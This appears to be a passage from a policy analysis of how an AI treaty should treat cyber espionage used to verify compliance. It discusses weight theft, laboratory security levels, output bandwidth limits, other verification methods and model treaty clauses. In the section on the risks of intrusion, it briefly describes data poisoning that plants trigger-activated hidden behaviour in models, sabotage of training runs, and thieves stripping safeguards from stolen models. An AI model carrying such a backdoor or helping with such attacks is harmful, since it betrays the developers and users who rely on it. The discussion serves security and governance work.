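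B could also become responsible through its own reply. If its foreign ministry wrote on Saturday morning that B had removed A's program and would do so again, B might be adopting the company's act as its own. Merely approving of the act wouldn't amount to adoption under the Commission's rules, but a careful ministry would still describe what the laboratory did without saying whether it approved.

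The company that cuts off A's access may not be in B. Salt Typhoon's operators broke into some devices only to reach other networks. If A's connection to the laboratory ran through a router in a third country, a telecommunications company there could end A's access by cleaning the router, without knowing about the laboratory. B would have done nothing, and the third country might not be a party to the treaty.

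A's use of contractors raises similar questions. The MIRI draft protects capabilities "employed by Parties", which would probably include a private firm that A hired to verify compliance. But several intelligence units may use the same firm, as the Salt Typhoon advisory indicates, and a unit not involved in verification might want the model weights. B could then argue that it had evicted a program that served two customers, only one of which was verifying.

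In most of these cases, A's claim against B would depend on what B's government had told the laboratory before the eviction. A could probably learn that only from another spy or hidden program, and would then have to decide whether to reveal that source too.

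## Protecting model weights against what verification would lose

Whether or not B is responsible for its engineers' actions, they had good reasons to remove A's program, because it could have done much more than read logs. A also had good reasons to plant it, since satellites can't show much of what an AI treaty might forbid.

### From the logs to the model

The American research organization RAND (2024) lists 38 ways an attacker might get at model weights. One is to expand access the attacker already has, for example by taking over an account with more permissions. A's program would be a good starting point for this. The software that writes a training log often also regularly saves copies of the unfinished model, so an intruder who can read the log may need only one more password to reach the weights.

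A stolen model is cheap to use. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but it puts the computing cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

An intruder could also take the laboratory's methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RAND report, uses "algorithmic insights" to mean the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or more efficient. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. These methods would be worth even more under a treaty that caps computation, because a laboratory couldn't make up for weaker ones by using more chips. If A's laboratories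 stole two years' worth of progress, they could achieve results in a permitted run that would otherwise have taken about nine times the computation, and A would still be complying with the cap.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen methods are useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply them. A state that negotiates an AI treaty because it fears its rival's laboratories probably has all three.

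If the intruder can change files as well as read them, it can damage the model. Kurosaki describes data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data to teach the model hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger brings out. This behaviour can survive standard safety training. Researchers showed that for as little as $60 an attacker could have poisoned parts of the web-scale datasets behind major models. That attack didn't require breaking into a laboratory, and someone already inside could choose the target more carefully.

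B can't rule out sabotage by looking at what A's program has done so far. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will and should be ready to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects, and gives an example of an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is spying on a developer's communications, devices and facilities. Theft of the weights and covert attacks on training runs come next. Saboteurs can use what the spying reveals to choose their targets. Training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so the engineers might blame a poor result on bad luck.

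Hacking groups have already used this kind of access outside AI. Kurosaki's example is Volt Typhoon, a group that American officials link to China. It got into US critical infrastructure without causing immediate damage, but its access mattered strategically because China might use it later. Borghard and Lonergan feared that a state might mistake treaty monitoring for preparation for an attack. But B might be right to suspect such preparation, because A's intelligence service could have orders to do both.

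B would run these risks with every intruder who found the flaw, not only with A. In 2017 the WannaCry attack hit 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND, and the NotPetya attack soon after cost more than $10 billion. Both exploited a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had reportedly used for spying for years, until someone obtained and published its tool. Microsoft had issued a patch before the attacks, but many owners hadn't installed it. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

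A should worry about this too. If another state or a criminal gang copied the weights through the flaw A was using, A's verification would have helped spread the kind of AI the treaty was meant to contain. Thieves can remove a model's safeguards, and its developer can't recall the copy. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of recommendations for a possible US government effort to build highly capable AI, advises the project to prepare for crisis diplomacy with whoever ends up holding stolen weights. A treaty that stopped every large training run could still fail this way, because someone who has copied a finished model doesn't need to train one.

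### How secure the laboratories are

RAND describes five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers a laboratory could probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops most professional hackers who aren't making a special effort. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. A laboratory at SL4 could probably stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers. At SL5 it could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible".

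A literal non-interference duty would conflict with the measures RAND recommends at every level. Even at SL1 a laboratory updates its software, and it does so more often at SL2 and SL3. At SL3 it also checks frequently for signs of a break-in and sets up decoy systems to catch intruders. At SL4 its security team must be able to discover unknown flaws, and at SL5 it actively searches for the most serious ones. B's laboratory could hardly do all this without interfering with A's access.

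RAND's experts disagreed about how much the higher security levels would help. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, estimates that the leading AI companies are at roughly SL3, which would not keep out state hackers. It also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, when an unauthorized group reached the restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, though using a model isn't the same as copying its weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes a first set of requirements for AI data centres at the highest security level, and its references include US government standards for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence.

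In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI wrote that tighter security in its research environments had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research". Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI's requirements for work on its Astra model included isolated test environments, restricted network access and broader monitoring. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI placed particular emphasis on the encryption that protects Astra's weights.

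OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A thief who copied such a model could use it to break into other laboratories and steal their models too.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of the company's models among its aims. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 safety policy, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that it names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry and wants companies to guard against insiders, including the chief executive. These statements describe goals and are little evidence of how well the protections work. But if the protections do work, they will stop many foreign spy programs, including any used only to verify a treaty. A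 would then lose its view of the networks even though no developer had set out to interfere with verification.

### Two terabytes through a narrow connection

One defence available to B is to limit how fast data can leave the laboratory's cluster. This hinders a thief much more than a verifier, because model weights are much larger than the logs a verifier needs.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up 2 bytes. The weights then fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying them over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second would take about 44 hours. If the laboratory limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second, copying them would take about 185 days, but a 10-megabyte training log could still be copied in 80 seconds.

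The table adds two cases. A thief might compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, which usually makes the model somewhat worse. The thief might also want the laboratory's training code, assumed here to be 50,000 lines of 40 characters each.

| What leaves the cluster | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days |
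| Compressed weights | 0.5 terabytes | 11 hours | 46 days |
| A training log | 10 megabytes | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Training code | 2 megabytes | 0.16 seconds | 16 seconds |

At the slower rate, the defenders have at least six weeks to notice that someone is copying the weights. RAND includes hardware limits on output among its measures for SL4, but its experts argued heatedly about them. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would hardly restrict legitimate work, while others thought the limits were ineffective and would severely harm it.

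Part of the disagreement may come from different assumptions about what the cluster is for. A connection of one megabit per second carries about 125,000 characters of text a second, enough to serve 1,250 people at once if each receives 100 characters a second. That might be plenty for a cluster that only trains models, but far too little for a popular chatbot.

A limit also protects only the copies of the weights behind it. Researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, according to *Security*, a talk for the research organization FAR.AI.

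A would have trouble calling an output limit interference, because the limit applies to all outgoing traffic and leaves A's program running. But the limit would weaken B's case for evicting the program at once. If sending the weights out would take months, B has time to investigate and perhaps to ask A's government about the program.

But the limit doesn't protect the laboratory's methods. In the example, the training code can be sent out in a fifth of the time the log takes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that valuable methods have no natural "size defense", and some of the most important ones could leak in an overheard phone call. The limit also does little to prevent sabotage, because a saboteur only needs to send in a few instructions rather than copy out large files. So B would still have good reasons to evict an intruder that had no realistic chance of copying the weights.

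### What A would no longer see

Suppose B's laboratories become very good at finding intruders and evict every one they find. A can still see new data centres, power lines and cooling plants by satellite. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study of how states could check AI agreements, says that a state acting alone can learn the broad shape of a rival's activities in this way, such as its investment in chips and power, but can't reliably learn the details of the rival's computations.

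Those details matter for detecting some of the most worrying violations. If a treaty bans certain research, as the MIRI draft would, a small team could break the ban by testing a new training method on a modest number of chips in an ordinary office, with no change visible from above. B could also disguise a training run in a large data centre that openly serves customers, because the site would look much the same from above either way.

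B could also spread a run over several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart expect a state hiding a large run to do this, and they give 5,000 chips as an example of what one site might hold. A site with 5,000 H100 chips could reach the MIRI draft's training cap in less than two and a half days. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site would draw roughly 7 megawatts, as much as many factories do.

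If A can't look inside B's networks, it can't tell whether B is complying or cheating. In the example at the start, A's program was reporting that the run was staying under the cap, so when B's engineers removed the program, they removed the best evidence that B was complying. A's leaders would have to decide what to do without that evidence, and those who already distrusted B would find it easier to argue that B had something to hide.

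Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They expect a state that suspects a rival of seeking a decisive lead in AI to consider similar measures, and they doubt that a treaty to halt development would hold without verification. Each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own.

A could also argue that its program was the mildest option available. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* discusses the argument that states will escalate if their early attempts at sabotage fail. States may also escalate if their spying fails. If A can no longer read the logs, its generals may propose cutting the power to the data centre, and a wrong guess about what is happening inside would then do much more harm. On this view, B would be safer if it tolerated a program it could have removed.

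B can answer that it can't know it is dealing with the mildest option. But A's argument doesn't depend on what B knows. It would persuade a negotiator deciding, before anyone had planted anything, whether both countries would be better off tolerating some spying.

### Should a laboratory be too secure to spy on?

Hendrycks and colleagues go furthest in treating espionage as useful. They describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no state dares bid for domination through AI because its rivals would sabotage the project. For this to work, rivals need to understand each other's projects, so espionage supports the arrangement. The researchers also consider espionage easy, writing that an intelligence service needs only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging program Slack to spy on AI projects at most companies.

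They also think some protection can be dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. By analogy, Hendrycks and colleagues favour formal understandings that states won't fortify large data centres to protect a bid for dominance. A could extend this reasoning to B's network, arguing that if nobody can spy on or sabotage a laboratory, its owner can race ahead without fear.

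That would go beyond what they wrote. The fortifications they discuss are mainly bunkers to protect data centres from missiles. Elsewhere in the paper, they want governments to secure model weights against terrorists and small pariah states, and they give patching known flaws in developers' computers as an example of a well-defined task. They don't explain how a laboratory could patch the flaws that dangerous groups use while leaving enough open for a rival superpower to use.

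RAND's levels show how narrow that gap is. An SL3 laboratory might keep out terrorists and still be open to A's intelligence services. But North Korea is the kind of state Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, and RAND cites estimates that it spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on cyber operations. A laboratory would probably need SL4 to keep it out. At that level the most capable states might still get in if they gave an operation top priority, as A might when verifying an AI treaty. A laboratory could therefore in theory be secure against North Korea and still open to A, but no security team could tune its defences so finely, and RAND's experts couldn't even agree on what SL4 requires.

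Harack and colleagues are less confident in hacking. They accept that it can reveal important information, but think it unlikely to give a state reliable, continuing access to the details of everything a rival computes. This doesn't contradict the claim about Slack and the iPhone, because an analyst who reads researchers' messages may learn what they plan to train without learning what thousands of chips computed on a given day.

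The disagreement over treaties is sharper. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a moratorium partly because the means of verifying it don't exist. Harack and colleagues agree that states can't verify rules about data-centre computation today, but think they probably could after five years of serious effort. If they are right, the case for tolerating spies is weaker, because it depends on there being no alternative, and governments could probably develop one.

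Hendrycks and colleagues want alternatives too. They suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that states "need not rely on espionage alone". They also imagine AI systems that would examine a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory was complying, though they call the idea speculative. They never propose that a state promise to leave foreign hackers in its networks, so A would be relying on an extension of their argument.

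### What A could learn without hacking

How much A loses through an eviction depends on what it can learn by other methods. The table compares those methods with hacking, assuming that B may try to deceive A.

| Method | What A could detect | What A might miss | Whether A needs B's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Where large numbers of chips are | Chips made at home or bought long ago, and what any chip is computing | For tracking devices, but not for trade records |
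| Power monitoring | Very large sites | Small sites, and the difference between training and other work | Not for rough estimates |
| Thermal imaging | Hot buildings and cooling equipment | Underground sites, and what the chips are doing | No |
| Inspections | The number of chips, and whether declared work matches the records | Undeclared sites and research done elsewhere | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Almost anything an employee knows, including banned research | Work by a small team that keeps quiet | No, but B can obstruct them |
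| Hacking | What is on the machines A has reached | Everything on other machines, and any false data | No |

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centres, partly because few companies make advanced chips. Customs records could reveal an unexplained jump in imports, but Wasil and colleagues point out that a state could make its own chips or use older ones. Even with perfect tracking, A would know only where the chips were. It would need another method to find out whether they were being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

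Power readings help estimate size, but Wasil and colleagues expect rough readings to catch only large violations. B might mask a site's power consumption or put the site inside a power plant. Scher and Thiergart think it is hard to tell kinds of work apart by power consumption when the operator is trying to mislead the observer. It would be easier if the operator let inspectors see the code for a while.

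Infrared cameras can find a disguised building full of chips, because chips give off heat that is hard to mask. Wasil and colleagues mention that the owner could evade the cameras by building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water. Neither is cheap, and both involve construction that satellites might detect before the chips arrive.

Inspectors could do far more if B let them in. They could count chips, rerun declared work, and set up cameras to check that no chips left. Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler check that needs no access to code. The laboratory would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The laboratory could still use the groups to answer customers' questions, but it couldn't efficiently train a large model across them.

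These methods would take time to develop and install. Harack and colleagues think developers might design, build and install network monitoring devices in a data centre in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside AI chips would take several years to appear in a meaningful share of them. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that engineers could probably design and test in under two years, and that laboratories could add to existing chips. But the data centre's operator also has to accept the equipment, and both governments have to trust that it does only what it is meant to do.

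None of this would reveal banned research in a small office, so A would also need people to report it. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to. In one case, the bank Merrill Lynch paid a $415 million settlement and the whistleblowers received $83 million. A determined government could stop its researchers from contacting anyone, so Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors interview them regularly in person. Harack and colleagues think such a scheme could start quickly, but they wouldn't let an agreement depend on it alone, because people can be unreliable and the interviews raise their own security problems.

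Better laboratory security could also make whistleblowers rarer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want laboratories with valuable methods to divide up their work so that fewer people know all of it. At the highest levels of security, laboratories might also restrict researchers' travel and communication. Some of RAND's experts would cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. These measures protect a laboratory from spies, but they leave fewer employees who could recognise and report a violation. This would affect A even if the treaty had no clause on hacking, and A could fairly complain if B tightened these rules without offering inspections in return.

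For now, an eviction might hurt A less than it seems. If the leading laboratories are at about SL3, a capable intelligence service that loses one program can probably get another in. RAND notes that the most persistent intruders usually go undiscovered for years. A would be worse off if laboratories reached SL5 before both sides had installed monitoring equipment, because it would lose its spies before it had anything to replace them. Governments could reduce that risk by funding the equipment while they improve security. A duty to leave intruders alone would address that risk by keeping the laboratories weak, which would also leave them open to thieves.

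Undeclared sites give A a weaker argument for hacking than it might expect. A can't easily break into a site it doesn't know about, and once it knows about the site, it can ask for an inspection. B might be able to block that request under the MIRI draft, however.

A's argument is stronger if an illegal run is hidden in a declared data centre or B is handing over false records. In those cases, a copy of the logs is valuable and gives away few secrets, as long as the program can read nothing else. But B can't check this. Monitoring equipment that both governments had examined could collect the same logs without leaving B to guess what else was being read.

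Banned research remains the hardest case. To check whether B's researchers were working on a forbidden training method, A would have to read their notes or code, which would describe their permitted methods as well as any forbidden ones. A thief would want the same material, and it fits in a few megabytes. Even if A's intelligence service broke in only to verify the ban, it would obtain B's trade secrets, and B would have no reason to believe that A's own laboratories wouldn't use them.

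## Wording a clause that leaves defenders free

Negotiators can write the treaty so that B's engineers don't have to trust A's intelligence service. To do that, they need to agree on which of A's sensors the treaty protects and which of B's acts it forbids, preferably before anyone finds a foreign program on a server.

### Six ways to word the promise

Six kinds of wording could leave defenders free to expel intruders. Each is based on an existing treaty or draft, but the model sentences are illustrations that no treaty contains.

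Negotiators could define national technical means (NTM) by where the collecting happens. This *outside-only* definition takes the last item in the MIRI draft's list, "other remote-sensing capabilities", and makes it the rule for the whole list:

> National technical means collect information from outside the computers and networks that they observe.

A's satellites meet this definition and A's hidden program doesn't.

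A *neutral* wording would leave "cyber" in the definition but take it out of the non-interference duty. SALT II has an exclusion of this kind. A statement attached to Article XV of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) says that the concealment ban "does not preclude the testing of anti-missile defense penetration aids", such as decoys that help a warhead get past defences. For hacking, the sentence might be:

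> The obligation not to interfere does not extend to cyber collection, which this Agreement neither authorises nor prohibits.

A could go on hacking at its own risk, and B could go on evicting. The concealment ban would still apply to both.

The *current-practices* exception comes from the *Interim Agreement* of 1972, which spared existing ways of building and overhauling weapons. A version for networks would cover the non-interference duty as well as the concealment ban:

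> These obligations shall not require changes in current patching, monitoring, access-control or incident-response practices.

By 1987 American and Soviet negotiators had chosen "normal", a better word than "current". They exempted concealment that went with "normal" training, maintenance and operations where missiles were deployed.

The test-ban treaty supplies the *without-prejudice* right. For AI, negotiators would have to drop its limit to matters "not related to this Treaty":

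> Without prejudice to each Party's right to protect model weights and other secrets, no Party shall interfere with another's national technical means.

A *purpose test* would look at why B acted. SALT II defined deliberate concealment by the intention to hinder verification. This version is narrower, because B must have had a violation to hide:

> A Party breaks these obligations only if it acts in order to hide a violation of this Agreement.

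Finally, negotiators could write a *closed list*. SALT II did this for one kind of concealment when it banned shelters that impede verification over missile silos. A list for the non-interference duty could take its verbs from *Article IV*, the American analysis of the test-ban treaty, and leave out that document's catch-all "or otherwise interfere with":

> No Party shall destroy, blind or jam another Party's satellites, aircraft, ships or ground stations. These obligations forbid nothing else.

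### Where the wordings disagree

The table shows whether each wording allows each of the seven defensive acts, assuming A's program only verifies, A's break-in was lawful and B is responsible for what its engineers do. "Allowed" means only that the wording doesn't forbid the act, though other law might.

| Defensive act | Outside-only | Neutral | Current practices | Without prejudice | Purpose test | Closed list |
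|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A routine patch | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Changing all credentials | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Evicting a known foreign service | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if secrets were at risk | Allowed | Allowed |
| Disconnecting a whole laboratory | Usually allowed | Depends on aim | Unclear | Allowed if secrets were at risk | Depends on aim | Allowed |
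| Evicting just before a suspected violation | Allowed | Depends on aim | Allowed | Allowed if secrets were at risk | Depends on aim | Allowed |
| Feeding the intruder false data | Allowed | Depends on aim | Unclear | Unclear | Depends on aim | Allowed |
| Attacking the intruder's servers | Allowed | Allowed | Breach | Unclear | Depends on aim | Allowed |

Any of the six wordings would let B's engineers patch the flaw and change the passwords, and nearly all would let them evict A without conditions. The without-prejudice right applies only if the program could have reached a secret, but a laboratory could almost always identify such a secret.

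The wordings differ more on disconnecting the whole laboratory. Under the outside-only definition, B may cut off A's program, because the program isn't NTM. But A may also have been measuring the laboratory's traffic from outside, and if B disconnected to defeat that measurement, it breached the concealment ban. Under the neutral wording, the ban still covers hacking, so B's aim matters in both cases. It is unclear whether the current-practices exception applies, because security teams often disconnect an infected machine but seldom an entire site.

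The purpose test is meant to prohibit evicting A the night before an illegal run, and it does so if A can prove the purpose. The neutral wording might also prohibit the eviction, through the concealment ban. The current-practices exception would allow it, because removing intruders is a current practice regardless of timing. The without-prejudice right would also allow it, because the weights were at risk that night too.

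The outside-only definition and the closed list do worst on false data. A can tolerate losing a program, but these wordings would let B keep the program running and forge the data it reads. The purpose test would also allow this if the real run was legal. Even then, once A discovered the forgery, it would have no reason to believe B's next set of logs. Under the current-practices exception, B could point to the sandboxes that security teams already use. A would answer that those teams use them to study attackers, not to mislead a treaty partner.

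Simply removing hacking from the treaty's protection is risky because B might attack A's servers. Under the outside-only and neutral wordings, general international law would govern such attacks. The current-practices exception is stricter because laboratories don't normally attack other people's computers. Under the without-prejudice right, B might claim that it attacked a server to erase stolen weights, and the word "protect" doesn't settle whether the right covers that.

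The table leaves out satellites, which the purpose test would let B blind as long as it had no violation to hide.

### A violator with a security policy

The main objection to a security exception is that a violator would describe any concealment as security. Suppose B plans a run far above the cap. In the weeks before, it removes every intruder it can find, encrypts its internal traffic and takes the cluster off the internet. An honest laboratory about to train an expensive but legal model might do the same. When A complains, B says it was protecting the weights, and A can't show otherwise.

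The American reading of the test ban would make it easier to leave defenders free. *Article IV* describes each state's right to protect sensitive installations as a right to take measures "it deems necessary", which is broader than the treaty's own wording. Under that reading, each government decides for itself what is necessary, so it will seldom be in breach.

The ABM Treaty exempted some radars based on their purpose, and this exception led to one of the longest compliance disputes of the Cold War. The parties agreed to restrict powerful phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can help guide missile defences. But an agreed interpretation, published with the *Interim Agreement*, exempted radars used for "tracking objects in outer space" or as NTM. In 1983 American satellites found a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviet government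 said it was for tracking objects in space, but the US government said it was for early warning of missile attack. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward.

*National Security Decision Directive 313*, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, instructed American delegates to the treaty's third five-year review to get the Soviets to agree to dismantle the radar. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in October 1989 that the radar violated the treaty.

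The false purpose therefore remained the official explanation for six years, but Washington never believed it, because analysts could see where the radar stood and which way it faced. A firewall has no such visible signs of its purpose, and B's reasons for installing it would be in orders and messages that A can't read. The exception therefore needs tests that don't depend on B's motives.

### Narrowing the excuse

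One test is whether B uses the measure generally. If B isolates one cluster and leaves ten similar ones online, A can reasonably ask what is different about the first. A has little reason to question a patch that all of B's laboratories install.

SALT II went further by requiring visible proof for an exemption. An aircraft of a heavy-bomber type was exempt from the treaty's limits only if it had "functionally related observable differences", visible features showing that it couldn't perform a heavy bomber's mission. The Soviet Union had six months to give 31 Myasishchev tankers such features. B could do something similar by showing inspectors that a cluster cut off from the internet still had working power meters and cameras.

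The general-practice test has two weaknesses. Few laboratories train the largest models, so the first to adopt a good defence would be doing something unusual. B's government can also make any measure general by ordering every laboratory to adopt it. A would then lose its view of all of them at once, and could not object that any one laboratory's defences were unusual. An agreed list of accepted practices would help with the first problem, but not much with the second.

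The clause could also require B to answer questions after a large disconnection. The obvious model is the Standing Consultative Commission. Its American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, described its methods in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The commission could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed, which Buchheim thought had made the exchanges more candid and helped the commission solve problems. This confidentiality would suit two governments discussing an intrusion, but the parties gave information only "on a voluntary basis".

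Reagan was less satisfied. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, written after his October 1986 meeting with Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik, he complained that Moscow had neither corrected its violations nor explained itself adequately, despite extensive exchanges in the commission and elsewhere. He was not a neutral judge, but he had a point that voluntary answers can be inadequate. A useful duty would require B to produce specific evidence, such as a record of what the chips did while they were offline. The duty should also start automatically, so that A could get its answer without complaining and thereby admitting that it had a program in the laboratory.

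The trigger should depend on how much computation B could have done. The MIRI draft caps new models at 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models at 10²³. At full rated speed, 1,000 H100 chips would reach the lower limit in about 28 hours, and 100,000 would reach it in 17 minutes. B can't be expected to file a report every time a large data centre loses its connection for 17 minutes, so the duty needs a minimum period, perhaps a day. But in a day the larger cluster could perform more than eight times the computation the treaty allows for a new model. A would have to rely on the draft's on-site inspectors, cameras and meters, which don't need the laboratory's internet connection to keep recording.

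Governments will bargain over the numbers regardless of the arithmetic. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. In his view, both figures were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

If B gives a poor answer, Article VII of the MIRI draft offers a strong remedy. When the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) finds that its methods can't give enough assurance about a set of chips, the owner must switch them off. But the United States and China can each veto the agency's decisions, so if B is one of them, it could keep its chips running.

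A ban on feeding false data would restrict honest defenders very little. B could still delete A's program or run a sandbox full of invented customer files, but it couldn't forge its training records to make A believe B was complying. A would have trouble detecting a forgery without a second source, such as an employee. The draft already protects people who report "falsification of declarations", and it could also protect those who report forged logs. Proof of forgery would give A a much better case than an eviction would, because a laboratory has many innocent reasons to remove an intruder and very few to forge logs for a treaty partner.

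B could also give A agreed access to make up for what A loses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) looks for ways to oversee work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, using methods that could protect secrets and still catch a state determined to cheat. This would cover the largest training runs but not banned research in a small office, since the study deliberately excludes smaller projects. Access also poses a risk to B. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors checking a data centre's computing power might also learn what security systems it uses, which would help anyone planning to break in. The MIRI draft would let sensitive sites have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. There is a precedent at nuclear facilities, where the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 1,400 surveillance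 cameras, according to Scher and colleagues. The parties could also exchange training records, as they once exchanged missile telemetry, but the records would have to arrive during the run because, as Daley points out, evidence that comes after someone has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning.

### What a verifier gives up, and who would sign

A would give up less under the outside-only and neutral wordings than it might seem. It could keep its program for as long as B failed to find it, and would lose only a right to complain, which it would probably never use openly. Its formal position would still be weaker. Wasil and colleagues find that NTM without hacking are weak against a concerted effort at concealment, so A should ask for inspections in return. A would give up slightly less under the neutral wording, because the concealment ban would still cover forged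 logs, but B would be somewhat unsure whether it could disconnect its laboratories.

Both wordings should appeal to Washington because they would let it keep avoiding the question of whether a break-in violates sovereignty. They would also fit its other commitments. Kurosaki describes the State Department's Pax Silica initiative, whose declaration has 24 signatories, including Britain and Japan. The signatories promise to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". A government that signed that declaration would find it hard to justify a later promise to leave Chinese hackers in its laboratories. China could accept the outside-only definition without contradicting its stated views on cyber sovereignty.

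Under the current-practices exception, A at first loses about as much as under the other wordings, but B's laboratories couldn't count on protection for better defences they adopted later. A state whose laboratories can't yet keep out foreign intelligence services would be foolish to sign a treaty with the word "current" in that exception.

The without-prejudice right hinders a verifier the most. Almost everything in an AI laboratory is close to some secret, so the right could excuse interference with satellites and antennas as well as the eviction of intruders. A state with valuable laboratories would like the right at first, but less so after considering how the other side could use it.

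The purpose test would probably help neither government. A would have to prove a violation before it could prove interference, and once it had proved the violation, it would have little need for the clause.

The closed list gives defenders the most certainty, but it gives A no protection for sensors invented later. Two governments that expect to invent better sensors might therefore refuse to sign it.

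Some states would lose under nearly all of these wordings. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that countries may need early agreements to avoid secrecy if they are to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. A government relying on that threat would want its rival's laboratories to stay open to intrusion. But the United States and China both have laboratories worth stealing from. Each would gain by signing if it fears theft more than it values legal protection for its hackers, who have always operated without it.

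### Articles II and X, redrafted

The strongest combination uses the outside-only definition and the neutral sentence together. It adds a right to protect secrets, limited by the general-practice test, along with the ban on false data and the duty to answer. This is again an illustration. In the definition from Article II of the MIRI draft, new words are in bold:

> National Technical Means (NTM) **comprises** satellite, aerial, signals, imagery (including thermal), and other remote-sensing capabilities employed by Parties **from outside the computers and networks they observe,** for verification consistent with this Agreement. **It does not include cyber collection, which means gathering information by entering computers or networks without their operator's permission.**

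In Article X, the lawfulness condition and the non-interference duty stay as they are. The concealment ban gains a second sentence:

> This obligation does not prevent a Party, or any entity within its jurisdiction, from protecting model weights and other secrets by security practices in general use.

Three new subparagraphs follow:

> (iv) This Agreement neither authorises nor prohibits cyber collection. Each Party, and any entity within its jurisdiction, may prevent or end it on computers and networks within that jurisdiction. (v) No Party shall falsify, or permit any entity within its jurisdiction to falsify, records of AI training or chip use to mislead another Party about compliance, however the other Party obtains those records. (vi) If a covered chip cluster loses its outside connections for 24 hours, or for long enough to exceed the Strict Post-training Threshold, whichever is longer,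 the Party concerned shall account to the CTB for the chips' use. The Party need not disclose any intrusion, flaw or security measure.

Article II uses "comprises" instead of "includes" because "includes" would have let A argue that the list was open and covered hacking. New sensors can still qualify as "other remote-sensing capabilities".

The revised clause removes "cyber" from the list in the definition of national technical means (NTM). This also fixes a problem elsewhere in Article X, which encourages parties to support each other's NTM against countries outside the agreement. With "cyber" in the definition, the article in effect encourages parties to help each other hack those countries.

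The phrase "from outside the computers and networks they observe" stops A from relabelling its program as a "signals" capability on the grounds that it reads network traffic. An antenna across the border would still qualify as one. The last sentence of the definition excludes hacking by name, so nobody has to infer the exclusion from a missing word. The words "without their operator's permission" keep the monitoring equipment that B accepts under Article VII from counting as cyber collection.

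The non-interference duty needs no exception once hacking is outside the definition. B may not blind a satellite even to protect its weights.

The concealment ban does need such a clause, because encryption and shielded rooms can block A's antennas as well as thieves. Article X already requires the agency and its inspectors to guard secrets, but it gives the inspected state no right to guard its own. The phrase "any entity within its jurisdiction" comes from the draft's rules on training and covers private laboratories. "In general use" replaces the word "current" from the 1972 text, so that defenders can improve their methods. The CTB could keep a list of accepted practices, since Article III lets its director-general propose changes to the technical definitions used in Article X, though the United States or China could veto them.

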